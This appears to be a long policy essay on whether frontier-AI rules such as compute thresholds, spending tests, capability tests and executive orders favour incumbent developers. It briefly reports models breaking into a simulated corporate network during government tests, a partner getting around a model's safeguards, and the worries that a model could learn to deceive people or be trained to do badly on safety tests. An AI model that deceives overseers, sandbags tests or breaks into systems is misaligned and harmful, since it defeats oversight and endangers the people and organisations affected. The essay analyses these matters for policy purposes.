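Events that same month suggest that the critics are focusing on the wrong office. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks. They had imposed them without a federal register of developers, so a government can block a model without a register, though having one might make this easier. An amendment allowing New York's office to reject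 a complete and accurate filing would confirm the critics' prediction. Years of routine filing would be evidence against the prediction, and so would licensing if it appeared first in places without a register.

Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* (2026) applies Stigler's argument to the federal reviews. It argues that a 30-day review is trivial for a company with a Washington office but "a wall for a small lab". Both leading companies complied within days. The post proposes using the number of models that meet the government's definition of a "covered frontier model" to judge whether their compliance was good citizenship or capture. The test is sensible, but the benchmark behind the definition is classified, so outsiders may not be able to apply the test.

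Incumbents might also gain by setting the standards. A law typically sets a general duty, such as managing catastrophic risk adequately, and officials who lack technical knowledge judge compliance by what the leading companies do. A rival with a different method must then adopt theirs or prove that its own is as good. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an essay carried by the free-market think tank R Street, cites the think tank's Adam Thierer for the view that incumbents often write AI regulation, and describes the result as guardrails that "double as moats". A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law because they would have little to change while competitors had to catch up.

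Much of this has an innocent explanation. The leading companies have the most experience with the most capable models, and some of their practices may be the best available. California and New York also let each developer write its own framework, so a challenger doesn't have to imitate Anthropic. An industry-funded standards body is more worrying. Hassabis modelled his on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, but Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a federal agency. An AI version without such laws or oversight would leave the companies to supervise themselves. The best evidence that a standard protected the companies that wrote the usual procedure would be assessors rejecting an equally safe challenger because it used a different one.

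### Models that nobody can recall

Critics have a stronger case about open-weight models. A law may require a developer to shut a model down, withdraw it, or monitor how people use it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all of these things, but a developer that has released the weights can't, because other people have copies. Applying the same rule to both therefore suits companies that host their own models and may be impossible for open-weight developers to follow.

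Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In November 2025, after Anthropic published a report on a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, and that Sacks was among those who saw a risk of regulatory capture.

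Amodei answers that the law would be responding to a real difference. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't cut off a user who is building a weapon or fix a safeguard that proves faulty. If a model could really help someone cause mass casualties, the developer's inability to recall it is a reason for more caution before release rather than for an exemption. In July 2026 he called for mandatory testing but stopped short of supporting a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

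Both sides may be right, since the duty could be justified and still remove the incumbents' cheapest competitors. Much depends on whether regulators accept thorough testing before release in place of control over the model afterwards. If an open-weight developer could release a model that passed the tests, the rule would be screening for danger. If it still could not release the model, and people misused open models no more than closed ones of similar ability, the critics' explanation would be better. The California and New York laws mainly require developers to publish and report information, which an open-weight developer can do.

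### Slowing everyone down

Some critics of the 2026 proposals think a coordinated slowdown would greatly benefit the leading companies, which would keep their customers, data centres and revenue while their challengers lost the chance to overtake them. Townhall observed in September that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all supported slowing the most advanced development, and that the slowdown would apply to everyone. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed a petition in July asking Washington to build international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control.

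Whether a slowdown freezes the ranking depends on its design. Suppose the leader trains with 10^27 operations and triples its compute each year, while a challenger starts at 10^26 and multiplies its compute by ten each year. The challenger would catch up in just under two years. If a rule limited everyone to tripling their compute each year, the challenger would never catch up. But if the rule capped everyone at 10^27 operations, the challenger would catch up within a year.

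Townhall's criticism therefore applies to limits on the rate of growth and not to a fixed ceiling, which would hurt the leaders most. The critics would have a good case if the gap between the leaders and the companies behind them stayed constant or widened during a slowdown. If the gap narrowed, the policy would have held back the leaders more than their competitors.

### Exclusion and dilution

Ramzanali and Lenhart, writing on 2 December 2026, agree with these critics that a few companies have too much power but disagree about the cause. They argue that rules for a handful of frontier developers may be necessary but do not address the underlying markets. AI companies depend on cloud computing and large stores of data, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Big technology companies already dominate those markets. A start-up could be exempt from every duty that applies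 above 10^26 operations and still have to rent its chips from a company it hoped to replace.

They want Congress to create an expert agency with power over competition, data protection and safety testing. If they are right, repealing every compute threshold would do little to help challengers. Supporters of the thresholds can fairly reply that a safety law does not have to fix the market for cloud computing, as long as nobody presents it as competition policy.

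Ramzanali and Lenhart also suspect a different kind of capture from the one Andreessen and Ng fear. In their version, the rules become too light to constrain the incumbents, rather than too heavy for rivals. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and it set such strict conditions for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

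| | Capture by exclusion | Capture by dilution |
|---|---|---|
| What incumbents would ask for | Costly duties that reach smaller rivals, such as approvals or a lower threshold | Lighter duties, a higher threshold and an override of stricter state law |
| What would happen to challengers | Fewer would reach the frontier | Little would change |
| What would happen to incumbents' safety practices | They might improve, at a cost the incumbents can bear | They would stay as they were |
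| What would help | Exemptions, cheaper compliance, more assessors | Stronger duties, independent assessors, penalties |

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared weak rules or none. Across the 17 interviews, only three experts raised the use of AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee described industry efforts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted lower thresholds. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews took place before any of the American frontier laws had passed.

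The two diagnoses can lead to opposite remedies. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, warned the House that "paperwork favors the powerful" and asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, leaving oversight to a federal standards centre. If the main danger is that rules exclude challengers, removing state requirements would help those challengers. If the main danger is that incumbents dilute the rules, removing state requirements would give incumbents what they want, unless Congress replaced the state laws with equally strong ones.

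A single duty can burden smaller developers and still fail to protect the public. Suppose a yearly audit costs $20 million and checks only whether a company followed its own weak framework. It would barely affect a developer earning $10 billion, and would not make its models safer. A challenger earning $100 million would have to spend a fifth of that on the audit if the law covered it. A cheaper audit would help the challenger but leave the public no better protected. A more demanding one could protect the public, but without an exemption it could also drive the challenger out.

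## The case for a different trigger

Some people want governments to regulate frontier AI but think training compute is the wrong way to decide whom to regulate. They would instead base the duties on factors such as how people use a model, which company builds it, what abilities it shows in tests, or a combination of these. Each choice changes which companies the rules cover, and therefore how much the rules favour incumbents. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted particular models without any statutory trigger.

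### How people use the model

Governor Newsom made the best-known argument for a trigger based on use when he vetoed SB 1047. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system while exempting a smaller, specialised model that was just as dangerous. He worried that this would give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

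These two objections call for different laws. If the concern is high-risk settings, the law should cover a hospital that sorts patients with a small model or an insurer that uses one to reject claims, even though neither model would come near 10^26 operations. A list of settings wouldn't address small models with dangerous abilities, because someone could design a pathogen on a computer at home. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold with lighter duties, so he may have objected less to the threshold than to the duties the earlier bill attached to it.

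A law based purely on use would exempt a laboratory that trained an enormous model and sold it for drafting letters, even though another customer could use the same model to look for security flaws in a power company's software. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy writer Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan add that some of the worst risks arise before anyone uses the model. They point out that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its users will have little chance of noticing or fixing this.

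They also think use-based rules can cost more than rules for developers because many more people have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service, and it counted small choices along the way as decisions. On their reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the post. The employer in their example is a small business, and they say the bill exempted small businesses that merely used AI, but the point still holds for larger employers.

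The obvious way to evade such a law is to claim that a person makes the decision and uses the software only for advice. A broad definition like the one in the Texas bill makes that harder, but it also produces absurd results like the job advertisement.

Use-based rules favour incumbents in frontier development less than a compute threshold does, because they impose no obligations on training. That helps explain why Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies trying to build frontier models, prefers use-based rules. Incumbents may regain some of their advantage when developers try to sell their models, because a bank that must document every AI system it uses will probably want a supplier with a compliance department.

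### The company that builds it

Ball had already argued against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Dodd-Frank Act regulates larger banks more strictly, and although this distorts their behaviour somewhat, banks still want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost. Developers already try to get the same results with less of it, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to. Ball thought governments had chosen compute mainly because it turned a confusing new industry into a number officials could understand, much as France's revolutionary government replaced a jumble of local measures with the kilogram.

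He expected compute thresholds to fail in one of two ways. If officials kept raising the threshold to keep up with the leading companies, smaller companies would soon build models with the same abilities while staying below it. If officials left it at about 10^26, they would eventually supervise much of the industry. At the time, he wanted governments to amend existing law and develop voluntary testing standards instead, and to impose at most a reporting requirement on the largest training runs.

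His point about costs is stronger for mid-sized developers than for the leaders, who have tended to spend their savings on a more capable model. But he was right that a company can use less compute for a model without scaling back its own ambitions. It is much harder for a company to cut its whole research budget without scaling them back.

In 2025 he and Ramakrishnan proposed using that budget as the trigger. Their illustrative text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

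One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give is that some dangers come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold on its own. They compare drugs with banking. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

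The other reason is that compute thresholds raise questions that legislators would rather not answer. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training? If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to build a small model below the threshold, should the law cover the small model too? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawyers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

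A company covered because of its spending could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, so no one would have to decide what counts as a new model. This would also cover a laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers, a case that the publication duties in American laws can miss.

The spending test and the compute test would sort some companies quite differently:

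- A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on many models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would be covered by its spending but would never cross 10^26.
- A developer that spends $900 million a year would be exempt. Yet at the 2024 price of about $139 million for a run of 10^26 operations, it could pay for six of them in a year.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, while a fixed spending threshold lets a company use more compute before it is covered. The spending test therefore burdens entrants less, and of the four approaches it probably favours incumbents least. For the same reason, it does the least to address danger from models behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their proposal would not be enough if models well behind the leaders could help many people build biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer.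 They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

Companies could try to evade the test by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious among so few firms. A dispute over definitions seems more likely, because their sample text counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, roughly human-level abilities, and a company could describe some of its work as narrower.

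They also allow for a compromise, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations triggers duties that cover everything the company does. American legislators have since ended up fairly close to this, with added tiers based on revenue or spending.

### What the model can do

If the worry is that a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the most direct trigger is a test of whether it can. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation. A capability-based trigger would cover a small model with dangerous abilities and exempt a very large one without them.

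OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also need regular outside assessments, but the document does not define those thresholds.

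Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for a "capability-based" approach but did not specify a capability test for coverage. He wanted the rules to apply to a handful of "well-resourced laboratories", which describes a company's wealth rather than its model's abilities, and he noted OpenAI's support for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which use compute thresholds. By "capability-based" he may mean mostly that stronger models should carry heavier duties, not that a test should decide who is covered.

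Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that in June Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

The main problem is that test results come too late to trigger duties that apply during training, such as protection against theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if the law applies only once someone finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one. Legislators could reduce both problems by covering a developer's next model whenever its last one failed the tests, but this rule would still miss a newcomer's first dangerous model.

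One practical advantage of capability tests is that outsiders can repeat them. Bommasani and colleagues observe that checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. They also warn against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them, because hardly anyone complied with an earlier AI rule in New York that did so. A capability trigger would need outside testers from the start, both for this reason and because a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

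A capability trigger may be worse for a start-up than a compute threshold. Its founders can find out whether they have reached 10^26 operations by multiplying two numbers, but they need specialists in weapons and hacking to find out whether their model is dangerous, and the leading companies already employ such specialists. Unless the government pays for the tests, or uses a cheap measure to decide which models need them, a capability trigger probably favours incumbents more than a compute threshold does. The obvious cheap measure is training compute, so screening models this way tends to bring back the threshold that the capability trigger was meant to replace.

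### Several measures at once

Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for Newsom, sort the possible triggers into four types. Regulators in other fields already use all of them.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | When a developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with 10 or fewer workers skip some American injury records | At any time |
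| The cost of development | Training compute | Factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms with 45 million users | After release |

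They advise legislators to choose a trigger that fits the law's purpose. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, those worried about misuse can rely on tests, and those worried about disruption across society can count users. Compute is convenient, but it is only a proxy for some of these things.

Ordinary measures of company size could pick out the wrong companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have looked small by head count, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model. A giant retailer that was only experimenting with AI, however, could be covered. The $1 billion research test avoids that problem by counting only AI spending, but it could still miss a small developer like DeepSeek.

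The EU comes closest to combining all four types. The AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold, and its Annex XIII lists other criteria the Commission may consider. These include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the cost, time and energy used in training, test results, and reach, measured partly by whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. The Commission could therefore add a distilled model that took only 10^24 FLOP to train but performs nearly as well as the leading models and has thousands of business customers.

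How legislators combine the measures matters as much as which ones they choose. The heavier American tiers join them with "and", so a developer must exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue or spending threshold. Each added threshold exempts some developers, and a company can escape by staying under any one of them. The EU in effect uses "or", since a model can enter the top category through its compute or through the Commission's judgement. That is much harder to game, because if a developer reduces its compute, the Commission can still designate the model for its number of users or its benchmark scores.

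The drawback is that a start-up with a popular model can't be sure it will stay outside the top category, since 10,000 business customers is not many for a successful software company. Bommasani and colleagues still think legislators should allow for changes to what is measured as well as to the numbers. This is sensible for safety, but each power to make such changes gives officials more discretion, and a large company is better placed than a start-up to argue with them.

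### Restricting models without a trigger

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which contains a capability trigger of sorts. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials.

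Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train a model to cheat, but it also means a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. Because the test measures only hacking ability, it would miss a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at breaking into computers.

Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new models and worked with officials on the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Even so, on 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to two of those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

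The two sides disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to David Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

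The legal basis was shaky too. The department had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software was not one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that one rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's likely theory a considerable stretch, because customers see only the model's answers, not its code or parameters. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

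Three days later the department let approved partners use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. The letter named two products, and none of this depended on training compute, revenue or a published test.

### Is discretion safer for entrants?

Official discretion has so far done little visible harm to start-ups. The best-known restrictions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, and no small company had to file anything. Officials could also act quickly against a dangerous model of any size, which they could not do under a statute that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

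An entrant can't plan around rules it has never seen. The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's policy blueprint, says the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria.

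Access to officials also matters more when the criteria are vague. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the President sign an earlier version of the order, then dropped it after a few last-minute telephone calls. The June order does not define "trusted partner", and it tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that large companies may do better from this kind of bargaining than from a statute, while smaller ones struggle to catch up. Kristian Stout, who takes a more free-market position, approved of the order's ban on mandatory licensing in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026),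 but he similarly warned that the voluntary review could become a bottleneck that only the best-funded incumbents could get through.

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that officials later met them to set deadlines, including one for hiring an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The accord applies to its signers regardless of their compute or revenue, but companies that have not signed are left out of the meetings where officials work out what its terms mean.

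Anthropic's experience complicates the claim that discretion simply favours incumbents. Despite its money, lawyers and record of cooperation, it lost its two best models for more than two weeks. It was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Good relations with the administration may therefore count for more than size. Still, Anthropic had older models to sell in the meantime, while a start-up with one product and a few months of cash might not have survived.

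Competitors could also misuse flaw reports. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down a model whenever anyone reports a flaw. All models have flaws, so a competitor could probably find one to report. Under a statute with a stated standard of proof, the accused company would at least know what it had to answer.

On balance, a fixed rule looks safer for entrants. A company that has used 2 × 10^24 operations can tell from SB 53 that it has no obligations under the law. But SB 53 was already in force in June and did not restrain the Commerce Department, so enacting a clear threshold does not remove the department's discretion. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must give it standards and a defined process. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would be a start, because it requires a finding of imminent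 catastrophic risk and applies only to developers above 10^26 operations. Smaller companies would be protected from that power, but not from another export-control letter unless Congress also narrowed the department's existing authority.

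## Whether training compute still identifies dangerous models

A start-up can check in advance whether its model will exceed a fixed compute threshold, but that does little for the public if the threshold picks out the wrong models. The threshold can impose duties on the developer of a harmless model above the line (a false alarm) or impose none on the developer of a dangerous model below it (a miss).

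A compute threshold can cover harmless models (false alarms) and leave out dangerous ones (misses). People who think the rules protect incumbents mostly fear false alarms, because a challenger may have to pay for them, while people who worry about catastrophe mostly fear misses. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Suppose that eight of a year's new models are dangerous, and that six of them took more than 10^26 operations to train, as did 24 harmless ones. A threshold of 10^26 then produces 24 false alarms and two misses. Lowering it to 10^25 might bring in the two missed models and 100 more harmless ones. If testing costs $200,000 a model, the extra false alarms cost $20 million. Lowering the threshold is worth that cost if finding the two dangerous models reduces the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by more than two percentage points.

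Nobody can determine these numbers for real models because no agreed test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But researchers can track which models get the most alarming test results and how soon developers reproduce those results with less compute.

### What more compute buys

Scaling laws show how quickly a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as its developer adds compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a relation from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, roughly

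L ∝ C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute and L is, strictly, the part of the loss that more training can still remove. Ten times the compute cuts L by about 29%. Cutting it by 2%, which they treat as the smallest improvement anyone could reliably detect, takes about 14% more compute.

A model trained with 14% more compute than its rival is barely better, but one trained with a hundred times more should be much better. Training compute therefore suits a rule meant to separate the leading models from ordinary ones, as long as developers use similar methods and data and users run the models in similar ways, but none of those conditions holds very well any more.

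### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys, and it rises as researchers improve their methods. At the threefold yearly saving in the study that MIRI's researchers cite, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

in two years. After a third year the figure is 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

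Developers can save compute by reusing old models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, growing a large model out of a smaller trained one can save between 20% and 76% of the compute. Merging existing models takes even less compute. Ball's 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional describes how Sakana AI, a Japanese company, combined open-source models into a new one that beat each of them on benchmarks, without training anything from scratch.

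A compute threshold that rises with the frontier stops covering older abilities, which is easier to defend for cyberattacks than for biology. A hacking skill loses some of its value once defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits, so a model that alarms officials in 2026 might be routine in 2028. Help with making a pathogen would probably stay dangerous for much longer, because vaccines take far more time to develop and distribute than software updates.

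### Longer thinking

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when someone runs it. A user can get better results from a trained model by letting it reason longer, or by running it many times on the same problem and keeping the best answer.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is standard for a model's size improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. A user who raised that to 10^14 could get roughly the performance of a model trained with 10^26. Beyond a 1,000-fold increase, the benefit usually levels off, but it continues in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

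These are rough figures from experiments that mostly predate today's reasoning models. The method is also expensive, and a company that sells access to a model would have to pay the extra cost on every request. The expense is less of an obstacle to an attacker, who may need only one success. Hacking is also probably like coding in that it is usually possible to tell whether an attempt has worked, so inference compute is a more serious problem for safety than one would expect from its commercial cost.

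Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding unusually heavy inference compute to the training total. Developers would then be unable to estimate their total before training, because they cannot know how long each future user will let the model run.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) proposes controls on the use of models instead and examines 20, such as monitoring and cutting off users. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a downloaded model can remove its built-in safeguards. Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen.

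### Learning from other models and from practice

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation (training a new model on a stronger one's outputs) and related techniques can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to 90%. That looks too high for language models. In the direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance. Several of their larger figures are based only on the two models' sizes, which doesn't show that the smaller model is as capable. Others come from agents trained by trial and error, not from language models.

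A distilled model learns from a stronger one, so a dangerous ability usually has to appear in the stronger model before it can spread to models below the threshold. If the stronger model is above the threshold, officials at least have a chance to learn about the danger before it spreads.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success on practice tasks. The EU, California and New York count this compute, but a small amount of it can add a lot of ability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method of further training that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Such a method could make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations much better while barely bringing it closer to 10^26.

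OpenAI's models show that training compute is now only loosely linked to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet's predecessor took roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3, which passed 10^26. If those estimates are right, the model that was better at coding was below the American threshold and the other was probably above it. OpenAI then stopped making each new GPT about a hundred times larger, a pattern that would have required 10^27 operations for GPT-5.

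### Specialised models

A biological model's training data can matter more than its training compute. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual formula, training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the American threshold. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Adding those genomes back could make the model more dangerous with little extra compute.

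The current American statutes define frontier models as general-purpose models, so lowering the threshold of 10^26 operations would still leave specialized models uncovered.

### Hooker's critique, two years on

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of her essay for policymakers, argues that better data, new designs and improvements after training can raise a model's ability without more training compute. Risk also depends on things that compute doesn't measure, such as where people use the model and what safety work its developer has done. And since probably no existing model had reached the thresholds, officials might neglect harms that were already happening.

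The most striking evidence was a list of small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better on a public leaderboard than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But comparing parameters exaggerates the difference in compute, because Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute, roughly 7.2 × 10^23 operations compared with 3.8 × 10^24. It was also released about seven months later. The example is good evidence that methods improve quickly, but much weaker evidence that officials can learn nothing from compute about models released at the same time.

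Hooker's point about inference has held up best. Two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1, a model built to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon followed. The complaint that no model was covered has held up least well, since leading developers have now passed 10^26 operations. Ansari goes further than Hooker's evidence did and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Ansari is right that compute does not determine capability, but a filter only requires compute to be a reasonable predictor, and test results from 2026 suggest that it still is for the strongest models.

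### The gravest capabilities measured in 2026

The clearest results concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

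The models started with access to the network but no password for its main systems, and had to take control of the research department's computers. AISI had not planted a route for them. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

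This does not prove that the models could break into a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one standard Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI expects that the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guide.

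Other tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met its own "Critical" rating. That rating covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

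OpenAI has not published the training compute of either Astra model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. It also estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 in March 2023, that rate would give about 5.6 × 10^27 by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was available. GPT-5's departure from the trend makes that figure unreliable. But GPT-6 Astra would be under the American threshold of 10^26 only if OpenAI's largest runs had grown by less than 60% a year. The models with the most serious measured hacking abilities are therefore very probably above the threshold.

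GPT-5.6 Sol may well be above the threshold too. If so, the threshold puts a model that never broke into Zero Energy in the same category as two that always did. Officials would have known from the threshold to look at OpenAI, but they needed the test to find out which of its models could break in.

### What attackers are using

In actual attacks, however, hackers have run automated tools with "cheap, capable open models" or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Martin also reported on 24 November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-driven attacks rise since September. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* adds that Russian hackers have been adapting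 and retraining open models for intelligence work.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Their speed, scale and cost had changed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that US polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of adults experiencing cyber incidents. The attacks have done real harm, but so far they are not evidence that a model below the threshold has a catastrophic ability. Some of them may have used models above the threshold, since resellers can offer access to the leading closed models.

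The greater worry is how quickly open models are catching up.

| Tester and date | Open-weight models | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
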